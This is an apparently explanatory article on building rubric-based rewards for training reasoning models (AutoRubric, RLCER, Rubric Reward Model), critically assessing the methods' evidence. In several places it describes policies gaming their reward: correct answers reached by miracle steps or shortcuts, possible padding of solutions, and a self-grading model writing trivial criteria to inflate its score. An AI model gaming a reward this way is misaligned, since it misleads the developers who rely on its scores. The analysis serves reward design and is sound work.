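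The outcome reward may be enough when only the answer's correctness matters and a program can check it reliably. Uesato and colleagues recommend step-level feedback mainly when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in education, or when the result cannot be fully checked.

If the main problem is final answers that contradict the reasoning, a consistency checker is the remedy that needs the least compute. It works best on multiple-choice questions, because the reasoning can give a verdict on each option. If the policy usually produces several correct solutions of differing quality, ranking them is a good option because it takes one grader call per problem and has the best training result among the general-purpose graders.

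A rubric is most useful when the answer follows from the reasoning as written, but the reasoning contains a miracle step or an unproved assumption. A consistency checker accepts such solutions, and a small general judge may miss the fault or flag sound solutions along with the faulty ones. A rubric also helps when the judge cannot solve the problem unaided or cannot see an image that the problem depends on. Writing rubrics is easiest to justify when training reuses the same problems many times, because each rubric can then grade hundreds of rollouts.

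A process reward model remains a reasonable way to choose among finished solutions. Using one as a training reward requires more caution, including regular checks for very short responses and a plan to retrain the reward model as the policy changes.

The hand-labeled sample used to test any grader should contain only responses with correct final answers. Otherwise, the grader could score well by checking the answer and ignoring the steps.

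## Building rubrics from the model's own solutions

Writing a rubric by hand for each of tens of thousands of training problems would take too much expert time. AutoRubric, which Jia and colleagues released in October 2025 and published in *Findings of ACL 2026*, instead builds rubrics from the policy's own correct solutions. If the policy sometimes solves a problem, it soon produces several correct solutions, and the steps they share may be the ones the answer depends on. A later method, RLCER, has the policy write new criteria throughout training and keeps those that correlate with correct answers.

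### Extracting the steps that correct solutions share

AutoRubric builds all its rubrics before the main training run:

1. Train the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for one pass through the data with an outcome reward, so that it solves more of the problems.
2. Have this model write eight solutions to each problem.
3. Keep the solutions with a correct final answer.
4. If more than three remain, give them to gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model, together with the question and the correct answer.
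5. Have that model compare the solutions and list the correct, necessary steps they share. These become the criteria.

Suppose five of the eight solutions to the door problem give 20 as the answer. Four are sound, and the fifth is the one that halves 20 and later jumps back to 20.

| Step | Correct solutions containing it |
|--|--|
| Divides the total width, 8.0, by 0.4 | 5 |
| Uses the 60° angle to show that each rhombus adds 0.4 | 4 |
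| Concludes from the division that there are 20 rhombuses | 4 |
| Halves 20 to get 10 | 1 |
| Calculates the long diagonal of a rhombus, 0.69 | 1 |

The first three steps become criteria. The rubric omits the other two, one because it is a mistake and the other because nothing depends on it.

The extracting model's prompt sets no minimum frequency for including something in the rubric. It requires the model to check every calculation, settle disagreements between solutions, and leave out a wrong calculation even if several solutions contain it. If the solutions have too many errors, the model returns no rubric. The policy writes all the solutions, and Jia and colleagues say that their method needs no stronger teacher model. But the model that checks the solutions is many times larger than the policy, so some of the rubrics' quality may come from its mathematical ability. The paper does not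 test a smaller extractor.

Each criterion is a full sentence, so the judge can compare meanings. An earlier method, R1-VL, used short key steps that a program could match as keywords. In one of the paper's examples, the rubric labels two lengths *a* and *b* while the solutions use *x*. The judge still distinguishes the sound solution from the one that mixes up segments BC and CD, although both end in the correct answer.

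The procedure produced rubrics for 26,144 of the 38,870 problems (67%), with an average of 3.47 criteria each. Sampling the solutions takes substantial compute, because eight per problem is about 311,000 solutions, a quarter of the number the policy writes during the four passes of the main run.

Two graduate students rated 100 of the rubrics from 1 to 5 for relevance and correctness, and the average was 4.18. Their ratings of the same rubric differed by 0.82 on average. A difference this small could arise by chance, so it is not evidence of the strong agreement the paper reports. If both raters had given threes, fours and fives at random, in proportions of 20%, 42% and 38%, the average rating would also have been 4.18 and the average difference 0.79. The ratings suggest that most of the rubrics are reasonable, but they do not reliably identify the bad ones.

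A rubric that looks reasonable may also grade poorly. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written and human-written rubrics on general tasks, found that judges using rubrics they generated themselves chose the better of two responses less than 60% of the time. With human-written rubrics, the best result was about 85%.

### Training with and without the rubrics

To find out what the rubrics contributed, Jia and colleagues trained the same model with rubrics, with a judge that had no problem-specific rubric, and with the outcome reward alone. These are the averages over five benchmarks:

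| Reward | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|--|--|--|--|
| Outcome and rubric | 55.26% | 53.24% | 2.02% |
| Outcome and judge without rubric | 53.11% | 49.43% | 3.68% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 47.06% | 6.69% |

The plain judge raised strict accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over outcome-only training, and the rubrics added another 3.8. Only the rubrics raised standard accuracy, by 1.5 points. The researchers checked 100 of the consistency verdicts by hand and found precision above 90% and recall above 85%, so errors in the measure are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

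How much the rubrics contributed is less certain. In *Prioritizing the Best*, the general judge reached 52.3% strict accuracy with the same starting model and judge model. That is almost as high as the result with rubrics here, though consistency was measured differently. Much of the 3.8-point difference could therefore come from a weak prompt for the plain judge, and a developer should try to improve that prompt before building rubrics.

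In another experiment, the researchers used rubrics for only 20% or 40% of the training problems, chosen at random from those that had one, and used the outcome reward alone for the rest. Accuracy rose with coverage, and strict accuracy rose more steeply. Even 20% coverage was clearly better than none. This suggests that a developer can start with a partial set of rubrics. It does not show how rubrics would affect the third of the problems that had none in any run.

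The rubric and outcome-only runs had similar training curves at first. Later, the answer reward began to fluctuate in the outcome-only run but kept rising smoothly in the rubric run. Inconsistent rollouts became more common in the outcome-only run and stayed rarer in the rubric run.

The rubric-trained model also wrote longer responses, which Jia and colleagues interpret as more extended and coherent reasoning. The grading instructions may explain part of the increase, because they let the judge accept implied explanations but require every calculation to be explicit. Writing out more calculations can therefore earn more reward.

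Strict accuracy does not test whether the reasoning steps are valid, so an appendix reports a separate check of them. At checkpoints from training step 160 to 280, GPT-4o rated 100 responses to MathVision benchmark problems on a scale from 0 to 1. It looked for unexplained jumps, calculation errors and reasoning steps that did not follow. The rubric-trained model scored higher throughout and gradually improved, while the outcome-trained model stayed flat or declined slightly.

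This is the paper's only quantitative evidence that rubrics made the steps more valid, and it is fairly weak. It covers one benchmark, and the researchers do not report how often GPT-4o's scores were right. The score also penalizes sudden changes of answer, so it partly measures consistency again. On the same samples, more than 20% of the outcome-trained model's responses were inconsistent, compared with about 10% of the rubric-trained model's. That difference alone could produce a gap in quality scores.

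### When shared steps are not necessary steps

The method assumes that a step found in most correct solutions is necessary to reach the answer. Jia and colleagues take this idea from work on sampling many solutions and trusting the majority. Trusting the majority works when mistakes differ from one solution to the next, but solutions from one model share that model's tendencies.

Comparing solutions is good at removing occasional faults but not habitual ones. Suppose the policy reaches four correct solutions. If each has a 20% chance of containing a certain fault, the chance that at least three contain it is 3%. If each has an 80% chance, that figure rises to 82%.

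The door problem shows how a habit could become a criterion. Suppose that three of the five correct solutions divide the width by the side of a rhombus and never mention the angle, one is sound, and one halves 20 as before. The division still appears in all five and the conclusion in four, but the angle now appears only once. A rubric based on what most solutions share would omit the angle and give the shortcut full marks. The extractor's check of the calculations would not prevent this, because 8.0 ÷ 0.4 = 20 is correct arithmetic. A careful extractor might notice the missing justification, but its instructions concern the steps that the solutions contain.

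If every solution leaves out the same necessary step, comparing them cannot recover it. In the problem about the functions *f* and *g*, the model checked that one pair worked for *n* = 1 but never proved that no other pair did. A rubric drawn from several such solutions would probably not require that proof.

The assumption can also penalize sound reasoning. If the policy usually solves a geometry problem with similar triangles and occasionally with coordinates, using similar triangles may become a criterion. A valid solution with coordinates would then lose reward, and training would favor the more common method. Steps that merely restate the question cause a milder problem. Nearly every solution contains them, so criteria that reward them do little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

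The extractor also receives only text, which limits it on problems with images. If most of the correct solutions misread a diagram in the same way, the extractor has no independent reading to compare them with. The correct answer may expose the mistake, but only if the misreading changes the answer.

Requiring four correct solutions gives some protection against luck. On a question with four options, eight blind guesses include at least four correct ones 11% of the time, and the extractor should then find that the solutions have little in common. The requirement also determines which problems receive a rubric:

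| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of at least four correct solutions out of eight |
|--|--|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% |

Most of the 12,726 problems without a rubric are therefore probably ones the model rarely solved, though some may be cases where the extractor found too many errors. On these problems, the policy still learns only from the outcome reward. The rubrics are concentrated on easier problems, where they can still rank solutions when every answer in a group is correct.

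The initial pass of outcome-only training is a compromise for the same reason. It makes correct solutions more common, which increases coverage, but it may also strengthen the shortcuts that the rubrics are supposed to exclude.

Working backward from the answer would test more directly whether a step is necessary. *RISED* (2026), which writes rubrics for agents in simulated environments, reports that extracting criteria directly from successful attempts was difficult. Its prompt first tells the model to start from the action that achieved the goal, trace the steps that action required, and remove irrelevant ones. In the door example, dividing by 0.4 requires knowing that each rhombus adds 0.4, which in turn requires the angle. Working backward could therefore identify the angle as necessary even if only one solution mentions it.

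Xie and colleagues instead show their rubric writer solutions with wrong answers as well as solutions with correct ones. Comparing the two should eliminate steps found in both, such as copying the side length from the question. A shortcut that usually gives the right answer would remain, because it appears mostly in solutions with correct answers.

### Writing and revising criteria during training

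AutoRubric's criteria stay the same while the policy changes. Once every rollout meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects which rollouts training reinforces. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore have the policy write new criteria throughout training, a method they call RLCER.

For each problem the policy writes eight rollouts. It then reads each rollout under a second prompt and proposes 5 to 15 criteria, which can reward merits or penalize flaws. A separate 4-billion-parameter verifier marks whether each rollout meets each criterion. A criterion counts towards the reward only if it passes two tests on these eight rollouts:

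- Meeting the criterion has a correlation above 0.2 with giving the correct answer.
- At least one rollout meets the criterion and at least one does not.

Suppose that four rollouts are right and four are wrong, and that three of the right ones and one of the wrong ones meet the criterion:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|--|--|--|
| Meets the criterion | 3 | 1 |
| Does not meet it | 1 | 3 |

For yes-or-no variables like these, the correlation is

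$$\phi = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

where *a* is the success rate of the rollouts that meet the criterion, *b* is the success rate of those that do not, *q* is the share that meet it, and μ is the share with a right answer. Here *a* is 3/4, *b* is 1/4, and *q* and μ are both 1/2, so the correlation is 0.5 and the criterion counts. Meeting it now earns extra reward, so the three right rollouts that do so score higher than the fourth.

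The threshold of 0.2 is lenient for such a small group. With four correct and four incorrect rollouts, a criterion passes if at least one more correct rollout than incorrect rollouts meets it. An irrelevant criterion that each rollout independently had a 50% chance of meeting would pass 36% of the time.

The policy also earns reward for the share of its proposed criteria that count. If six out of ten count, it receives 0.6, plus a fixed amount for using the correct format. This encourages it to replace criteria that every rollout now meets. Without such a safeguard, a model that grades itself by its own criteria could easily raise its score by writing a few trivial ones and satisfying them all, as *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns.

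If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass. Unlike AutoRubric, RLCER therefore cannot distinguish sound from unsound solutions on a problem that the policy always gets right. The published rule also needs a correction for criteria that describe a flaw. A useful criterion of this kind should apply mostly to wrong rollouts, so its correlation with correctness should be negative, but the formula accepts only positive correlations. As written, the rule would reject useful penalties and keep those that fall mainly on correct solutions.

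The policy learns to write criteria partly from a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. Before reinforcement learning, Sheng and colleagues trained the policy on 20,000 solutions and 20,000 rubrics from that model, which also provided the examples for training the verifier. At first, even the stronger model only produced criteria that the solution it was given already met. The researchers solved this by requiring every rubric to score that solution below the midpoint of the possible range.

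Writing a rubric for every rollout also takes a lot of compute. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, calculate that RLCER needs 8 rubrics and 64 judge calls for a group of eight rollouts, because the judge has to grade every rollout against every rubric. AutoRubric writes one rubric in advance and needs 8 calls, which still lengthened each training step by about 40%. *RuCL*, a method for models that work with text and images, uses general criteria instead of writing a rubric for each problem. It changes the criteria's weights as the model improves, starting with perception and moving on to logical reasoning.

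### What the controls show

Sheng and colleagues tested the criteria by training a model with the rubric reward alone. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME25, rose steadily. When they replaced the rubric reward with a random number between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve and dropped suddenly around step 200. They conclude that the criteria provide a meaningful signal even without an outcome reward.

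The correct answers still influenced the reward, because the researchers used them to select the criteria. On average, 69% of the right rollouts and 31% of the wrong ones meet a coin-toss criterion that passes the correlation test, only because the test selects criteria with that pattern. Eight rubrics can contain between 40 and 120 criteria. If dozens of irrelevant ones pass and the method adds up their scores, the right rollouts will usually score higher than the wrong ones, so the total will be close to an outcome reward.

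Many of RLCER's criteria are probably relevant. But the random control skipped the selection step, so it shows only that pure noise does not train the model. A more informative control would assign the verifier's marks at random and then apply the same correlation test. If accuracy still rose, the improvement would provide little evidence about the content of the criteria.

Another experiment avoids this issue. When the researchers added generated criteria to the prompt as hints, with no reward involved, Qwen3-8B solved more problems, so the wording of the criteria evidently helped. But a general reminder to check edge cases could also have this effect, so the result does not show that the criteria describe what a sound solution has to establish.

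To test the value of revision, Sheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for using the correct format but not for writing criteria that counted. Its average accuracy on three sets of competition problems ended lower than with the full method but higher than with outcome-only training. The average correlation between meeting the criteria and answering correctly stayed flat, but it rose under the full method. The reasoning reward rose over time without revision, as the policy learned to meet its criteria, but fell with revision, as the criteria became harder to meet.

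The accuracy result is the most useful of these. The policy earns reward for passing a correlation test, so a rise in correlation is expected and does not show that the criteria came to describe sound reasoning better.

The criteria may have become vaguer. Li and colleagues trained their own version of RLCER and examined its rubrics for 100 prompts. The share of criteria of 40 characters or fewer, which were mostly abstract labels, rose from 15.3% to 28.1%. The share that named a specific value or formula did not clearly increase. Li and colleagues used a smaller verifier than the original, and their prompts included subjects such as emotional support, although the training problems were all mathematics. The original model may have done better on mathematics.

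Even when rubrics are revised, they can still stop distinguishing between responses. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, followed a model that alternated between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics. Up to step 800, every response received the same reward in 27% to 32% of groups, and by step 1,000 the share was 44%. Their method switches to rubric training when too many groups have nearly identical high scores. With this method, the share stayed near 24%. These models answered general prompts without a separate outcome reward, but the same problem could arise in RLCER.

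### Choosing criteria by whether they predict the answer

RLCER selects criteria for reasoning using final answers, the same information an outcome reward uses, so a shortcut that often produces the right answer can pass the test. The criterion in the table above could be "derives the width of one rhombus from the angle" or, on a multiple-choice question, "first eliminates the implausible options". If three right rollouts and one wrong one meet the criterion, the correlation is 0.5 in either case.

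Conversely, a criterion for sound reasoning may fail the correlation test. The correlation depends on the difference in success rates between sound and unsound rollouts, which also determines how strongly an outcome reward favors sound reasoning. In the earlier examples, where half the rollouts were sound, the correlation equals the expected advantage of sound reasoning: 0.61 when 30% of unsound rollouts succeed and 0.14 when 80% do. In a large group, a perfect criterion for soundness would pass in the first case and fail in the second, where the outcome reward does less to favor sound reasoning. If the policy has memorized the answer, the correlation is zero.

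RLCER may still improve the reasoning in the first case. Its criteria can score one correct solution higher than another, but the reasons for the difference depend on which criteria the policy happens to propose.

The paper's own case study is not reassuring. The problem is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 whose digits are four consecutive numbers in any order. The correct answer is 149, but the model answers 131. For the digits 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, it counts only the years that begin with 2. It therefore misses 6 years that begin with 3 in the first set and 12 that begin with 3 or 4 in the second, which accounts for the full difference of 18.

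None of the generated criteria cover these omissions. They reward outlining the digit sets, using a clear structure such as bullet points, and avoiding repeated counting, and they penalize skipping checks and listing numbers by hand. According to the paper, the criterion against listing by hand identifies the key problem, but listing by hand would have worked if the model had listed every case. The prompt encourages such general criteria, since four of its five categories concern planning, checking, clarity and efficiency, and it discourages criteria so detailed that they apply to only one solution.

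Making criteria more specific does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics that widened the gap between the scores of better and worse responses. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model learned to put 80% of the weight on a criterion stating the correct area, 144. This criterion separates right answers from wrong ones very well, but it mostly repeats the outcome reward. In RLCER, a criterion that stated the correct answer would also pass easily.

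AutoRubric has a weaker form of the same circularity. Its extractor receives solutions selected by their final answers, so shortcuts that reach the right answer can enter its rubrics, but the extractor checks the mathematics before writing a criterion. RLCER has no comparable check. *EvoRubric* (2026), a later method for open-ended writing tasks, adds a separate verifying role that rejects invalid criteria before the method applies the same requirements as RLCER, which are varying scores and a correlation above 0.2.

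It would be better to validate criteria against evidence that does not depend on the final answer. *SkillCoach* (2026), which writes rubrics for how agents use skills, compares its rubrics with human-written lists of the key steps in each task, ignoring whether the agent succeeded. Revising the rubrics raised their coverage of the key steps from 72% to 84%. With even a few hundred such lists, a developer could measure how often AutoRubric or RLCER misses a necessary step.

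Changing the problem can also separate a shortcut from a necessary step. If the angle in the door problem changes, "uses the angle to find the width of one rhombus" still correlates with correct answers, but "divides the width by the side" no longer does. A criterion that describes a necessary step should keep correlating with correct answers across several such changes. Neither AutoRubric nor RLCER includes this test, which requires variants of the problem with known answers but no human labels.

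## Building rubrics with a stronger model

A stronger model may know a necessary step that all of the policy's own solutions leave out, and can write it into the rubric. Researchers first used this approach on questions whose answers a program can't check, such as requests for medical advice, and then adapted it to mathematics.

### Criteria from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, each working from the question and a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's responses against the rubrics.

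One question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is only that ethanol is the better solvent. The rubric also requires the response to contrast polar ethanol with non-polar benzene, and warns against treating boric acid as an ionic compound. o3-mini must have added these requirements from its knowledge of chemistry. But the rubric also requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", repeating what is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

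To find out how much the reference answers contributed, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|--|--|--|
| No rubric, one overall mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric for each question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, about the same as training with the best model-written ones. HealthBench also scores responses with physicians' rubrics, so it may favor a policy that has learned to satisfy rubrics. However, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rubric training also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than training on overall marks given without a reference answer.

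### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues adapted the idea to mathematics, where they wanted to stop rewarding correct answers with faulty reasoning. Their method has three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point rubric for each problem.
2. Gemini and a small baseline model write sample solutions, and Gemini scores each one from 0 to 10 against the rubric.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model, the Rubric Reward Model, learns to reproduce these scores. It then grades the policy's rollouts, and its score replaces the outcome reward.

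The rubrics target the six types of fault that the researchers had found, but they do not name these faults in the prompt. The researchers instruct Gemini to reserve points for stating a strategy, proving the properties it needs, and linking those properties to the conclusion. A solution with a miracle step loses points because it lacks such a link. Gemini must also avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and criteria specific to one method.

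The prompt illustrates this with a proof that four points form a square. A student can use side lengths, angles or diagonals, but must prove enough properties to rule out every other shape. Proving only that the sides are equal does not earn full marks, because a rhombus also has equal sides. Such a rubric is fair to different methods, but the grader must decide whether the proof is complete. Gemini seems able to do this. When people checked 1,320 of its scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.

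Gemini writes its rubrics without a reference answer, unlike the rubric writers in the medical study. The researchers had it solve each problem and discarded those it got wrong, which left about 9,000 of 10,000. This removes problems that are too hard for Gemini but does not guarantee good rubrics for the rest, since Gemini can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

The small model first learns from Gemini's written gradings and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

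$$R = 1-\frac{|s_{\text{pred}}-s_{\text{target}}|}{10}$$

where the two scores are its own and Gemini's. If it predicts 5 and Gemini gave 3, it earns 0.8. This is a lenient reward. If all eleven scores were equally common, a model that always predicted 5 would still earn 0.73 on average. The researchers balanced the sample across scores, and without that step constant guessing could have paid even better.

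### How the faults changed

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with the outcome reward and, in a separate run, with the Rubric Reward Model. They then counted the faults behind correct answers:

| Fault | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|--|--|--|--|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 | −22% |
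| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in the last row to more detailed reasoning. The rubric-trained model writes longer solutions, which give it more chances to make a small mistake in an otherwise coherent argument. In the reflection problem, for example, it proved its answer and then miscalculated a point while double-checking. This explanation is plausible, and such a slip matters much less than a miracle step. But the category also includes pairs of errors that cancel out, and the paper does not report how many of the additional cases were such pairs.

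The researchers also argue that the model was not padding its solutions to earn higher scores, because longer responses were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But padding that raised scores without making solutions more correct could produce the same negative correlation. The correlation between length and rubric score would be more informative.

The counts also exclude every response that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because a rubric reward could not have corrected their faults. Rubric training pushes the policy towards perfect scores, so this exclusion probably hides more of the rubric-trained model's faults than the outcome-trained model's. Hand labelling found faulty reasoning behind 33% of the rubric-trained model's correct answers and 38% of the outcome-trained model's. Miracle steps may well have become much rarer, but the table probably exaggerates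 the overall improvement.

### Comparing correct and flawed attempts

Xie and colleagues build rubrics by contrastive distillation. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, and a program sorts the attempts by whether the final answer is correct. GPT-5 then receives both groups and the correct answer, and writes a rubric of at most eight lines. The published set covers 16,560 mathematics problems, with an average of 4.6 suggested steps, 1.3 pitfalls and 0.7 bonuses per problem, plus a check of the final answer.

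One problem gives two equations for nonzero real numbers, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for the value of xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric, slightly condensed, is:

| Type | Criterion |
|--|--|
| Suggested step | Multiplies the equations to get (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12 |
| Suggested step | Expands the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) |
| Suggested step | Subtracts 2 to get xy + 1/(xy) = 10 |
| Pitfall | Expands the product wrongly, especially by omitting the 2 |
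| Bonus | Finds the value from the product without solving for x or y |
| Answer | Gives 10 |

Flawed attempts can reveal pitfalls that a correct solution doesn't, such as solvers' tendency to forget the 2. However, the flawed attempts here all come from GPT-5, and a much smaller policy may make different mistakes.

To check the rubrics, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge 51,583 criteria for about 8,000 problems. It accepted 98.0% as mathematically correct, relevant and properly labeled. With about six and a half criteria per problem, a 2% error rate would leave one rubric in eight with at least one bad criterion, if errors were independent. The true error rate may be higher, because two of the researchers checked 100 criteria and agreed with Gemini on 92. If those 100 were a random sample, Gemini had rejected about two of them, so the two researchers must have rejected between six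 and ten.

### The rubric or the stronger model?

In these mathematics studies, a model much stronger than the policy writes the rubrics. Any improvement over outcome-only training might therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, and a plain score from that model might have worked just as well. The AutoRubric experiments have a similar weakness, because Jia and colleagues compared a judge with and without rubrics written by a model larger than the judge.

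Mang and colleagues reply that explicit criteria make grading easier, so a weaker judge can do it reliably, and that a finished rubric can be reused by other judges and read and corrected by people. These are good reasons to use rubrics, but they do not show that rubrics caused the improvement. The researchers acknowledge this, and say cost kept them from running the comparison that would settle it, in which Gemini scores solutions without a rubric. They could probably run a cheaper version by having Gemini regrade the same sample solutions without rubrics and training a second small model on those scores.

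Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, ran a similar comparison with other models. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics using only grades from GPT-5.2 and measured its accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|--|--|
| None (before training) | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2's overall score, no rubric | 62.5% |
| Rubrics based on the problem alone | 60.8% |
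| Rubrics based on GPT-5.2's answers | 61.4% |
| Rubrics comparing GPT-5.2's answers with the policy's attempts | 65.0% |

The plain score produced 94% as much improvement as the best rubrics. Rubrics based only on GPT-5.2's answers did no better than the plain score. The comparative rubrics did better and stayed 2 to 3 percentage points ahead on three other sets of competition problems. Part of that lead may come from GPT-5.2 rewriting the comparative rubrics throughout training, whereas it wrote the rubrics in the two rows above them only once. The comparison measured only whether answers were correct, and rubrics may make more difference to the soundness of the reasoning.

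Other experiments suggest that more of the improvement comes from the rubric itself. Gunjal and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, their judge, write rubrics without reference answers. The policy trained on these rubrics scored 32.7% on HealthBench, compared with 23.9% for the policy trained on overall marks. No stronger model was involved, so the improvement must have come from using rubrics. Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less. Policies scored 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

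*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents. A 4-billion-parameter policy succeeded on 72.3% of tasks when it wrote its own rubrics and on 71.4% when the much larger model Kimi wrote them, a difference within the noise. With one general rubric for every subtask, success fell to 67.8%.

The type of task may explain why the results differ. A strong judge can often solve a mathematics problem itself and compare answers, so a rubric adds little. It cannot check medical advice this way. The strength of the judge also matters, since Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judges most. For mathematics, the clearest advantage of a rubric may therefore be that a cheaper judge can do the grading.

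The main comparison by Xie and colleagues does not settle the question because it does not test GPT-5's direct judgment as an alternative to rubrics. They applied the same rubrics either to whole responses or to individual steps. This keeps GPT-5's contribution constant, so the comparison can show whether grading individual steps helps.

### Two checks before training

A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 model picked the better of two responses 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the two responses, so some gap between good and poor rubrics was inevitable, but the poor ones evidently misled the model. Two checks on a sample of problems can reveal such rubrics before training starts.

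**Does the rubric accept a valid alternative solution?** The two equations above also have a longer solution. Substituting y = 4 − 1/x into the first equation gives 4x² − 12x + 3 = 0, so x = (3 ± √6)/2. Then xy = 5 ± 2√6, where the ± sign matches the one in x, and xy + 1/(xy) = 10 in both cases.

The rubric should reject a known false positive. For example, a solution might multiply the equations but forget the 2, get xy + 1/(xy) = 12, and then make a miracle step by writing 10 without explanation.

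A literal reading of the rubric gives these results:

| Solution | Suggested steps met | Pitfall | Bonus |
|--|--|--|--|
| Multiplies the equations correctly | 3 of 3 | No | Yes |
| Solves for x and y | 0 of 3 | No | No |
| Forgets the 2, then writes 10 | 1 of 3 | Yes | Debatable |

The faulty solution meets more of the suggested steps than the valid alternative. The pitfall penalty should still give it the lower score, but a lenient judge might also award it the bonus because it never solves for x or y. The paper gives the pitfall and the bonus equal and opposite weights, so the two would cancel and the faulty solution would have the higher total. Gemini 3 Flash's validity check could not detect this problem because every criterion in the rubric is correct and relevant.

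Rubrics may often penalize valid solutions that differ from the standard one. The prompt asks GPT-5 for the key steps of "the standard solution path". Xie and colleagues examined a sample of 100 rollouts and found that those with correct answers met only 74% of the suggested steps. Some of the missing steps probably reflect gaps in the reasoning, but others may reflect valid alternative methods. Hong and colleagues provide indirect evidence that penalizing such methods can harm training. When they based each comparative rubric on one GPT-5.2 answer instead of four, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0% to 47.1%. They argue that a rubric based on one answer copies that answer's choices and penalizes other valid solutions, though they did not count how often this happened.

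Valid alternatives for the first check should come from people or from a different family of models, and a person should confirm that each one is sound. Strong models often emphasize different things. In *RubricRM* (2026), a study of image generation and editing, Gemini, Claude and GPT models wrote rubrics for the same comparisons, and those rubrics overlapped by only about half.

For the second check, the best source of false positives is an outcome-only run of the same policy, because it shows which faults that policy gets rewarded for. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues use a related filter for general tasks. They give a model the rubric and two responses, one of which is known to be better, and discard the rubric if the model prefers the wrong one. A useless rubric would pass half the time with one pair, but only 3% of the time if it had to get five independent pairs right. For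 reasoning tasks, both solutions in a pair should have the correct final answer, so that the model can't use the answer to choose between them.

Both checks should use the judge that will grade the rollouts, since a good rubric does not help if the judge misapplies it. The sample does not need to be large. If the judge accepts all 100 valid alternatives in a sample, it probably wrongly rejects fewer than 3% of valid alternatives overall.

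## Turning rubric scores into a reward

The same rubric scores can train a model in quite different ways, depending on how a developer combines them with the outcome reward. Take the earlier group of eight rollouts: two correct and sound, two correct but unsound, and four wrong. Suppose that the sound ones have a rubric score of 1 and the other six have 0.25. Six ways of building the reward give these advantages:

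| Reward | Correct and sound | Correct but unsound | Wrong |
|--|--|--|--|
| Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half outcome, half rubric | +1.44 | +0.42 | −0.93 |
| Outcome plus a ranking of the correct rollouts | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Rubric only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Outcome multiplied by rubric | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Outcome and rubric normalized separately | +2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

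### Mixing and ranking

In the AutoRubric paper, Jia and colleagues use a weighted average of the two scores:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

With λ at 0.5, the rewards in the example are 1, 0.625 and 0.125. Their mean is 0.469 and their standard deviation 0.368, which gives the advantages in the table. Training still reinforces the unsound successes, but less than half as strongly as it would with the outcome reward alone.

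A heavier rubric weight would discourage them. In this group, their advantage turns negative once λ falls below about 0.27. But at any λ below 0.5, a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a correct one. At λ = 0.2, for example, a wrong rollout that meets every criterion gets 0.8, while a correct rollout with a rubric score of 0.25 gets 0.4.

The ranking reward in *Prioritizing the Best* avoids this problem. The judge sorts only the correct rollouts, and Jia and colleagues convert each one's place into a score:

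$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{b + c/2}{K-1} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Here K is the number of correct rollouts, b is how many of them the judge ranked below this one, and c is how many tied with it. Each sound rollout in the example beats two others and ties with one, so it gets 2.5/3 − 1/2 = +0.33, while each unsound one gets −0.33. Adding this score to the outcome reward at full weight gives 1.33 for sound rollouts, 0.67 for unsound ones and 0 for wrong ones. The ranking score never falls below −0.5, so a correct rollout always gets at least 0.5, which is more than a wrong one gets.

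But ranking discards the size of the differences. If all four correct rollouts are sound but the judge prefers some to others, the one ranked last loses as much reward as a badly flawed solution would in the same place. The judge has to use ties sensibly to prevent this.

### Easy problems, hard problems and the choice of weight

The advantage of an unsound success also depends on how many rollouts are correct. This table keeps the same scores and assumes that half of the correct rollouts are sound:

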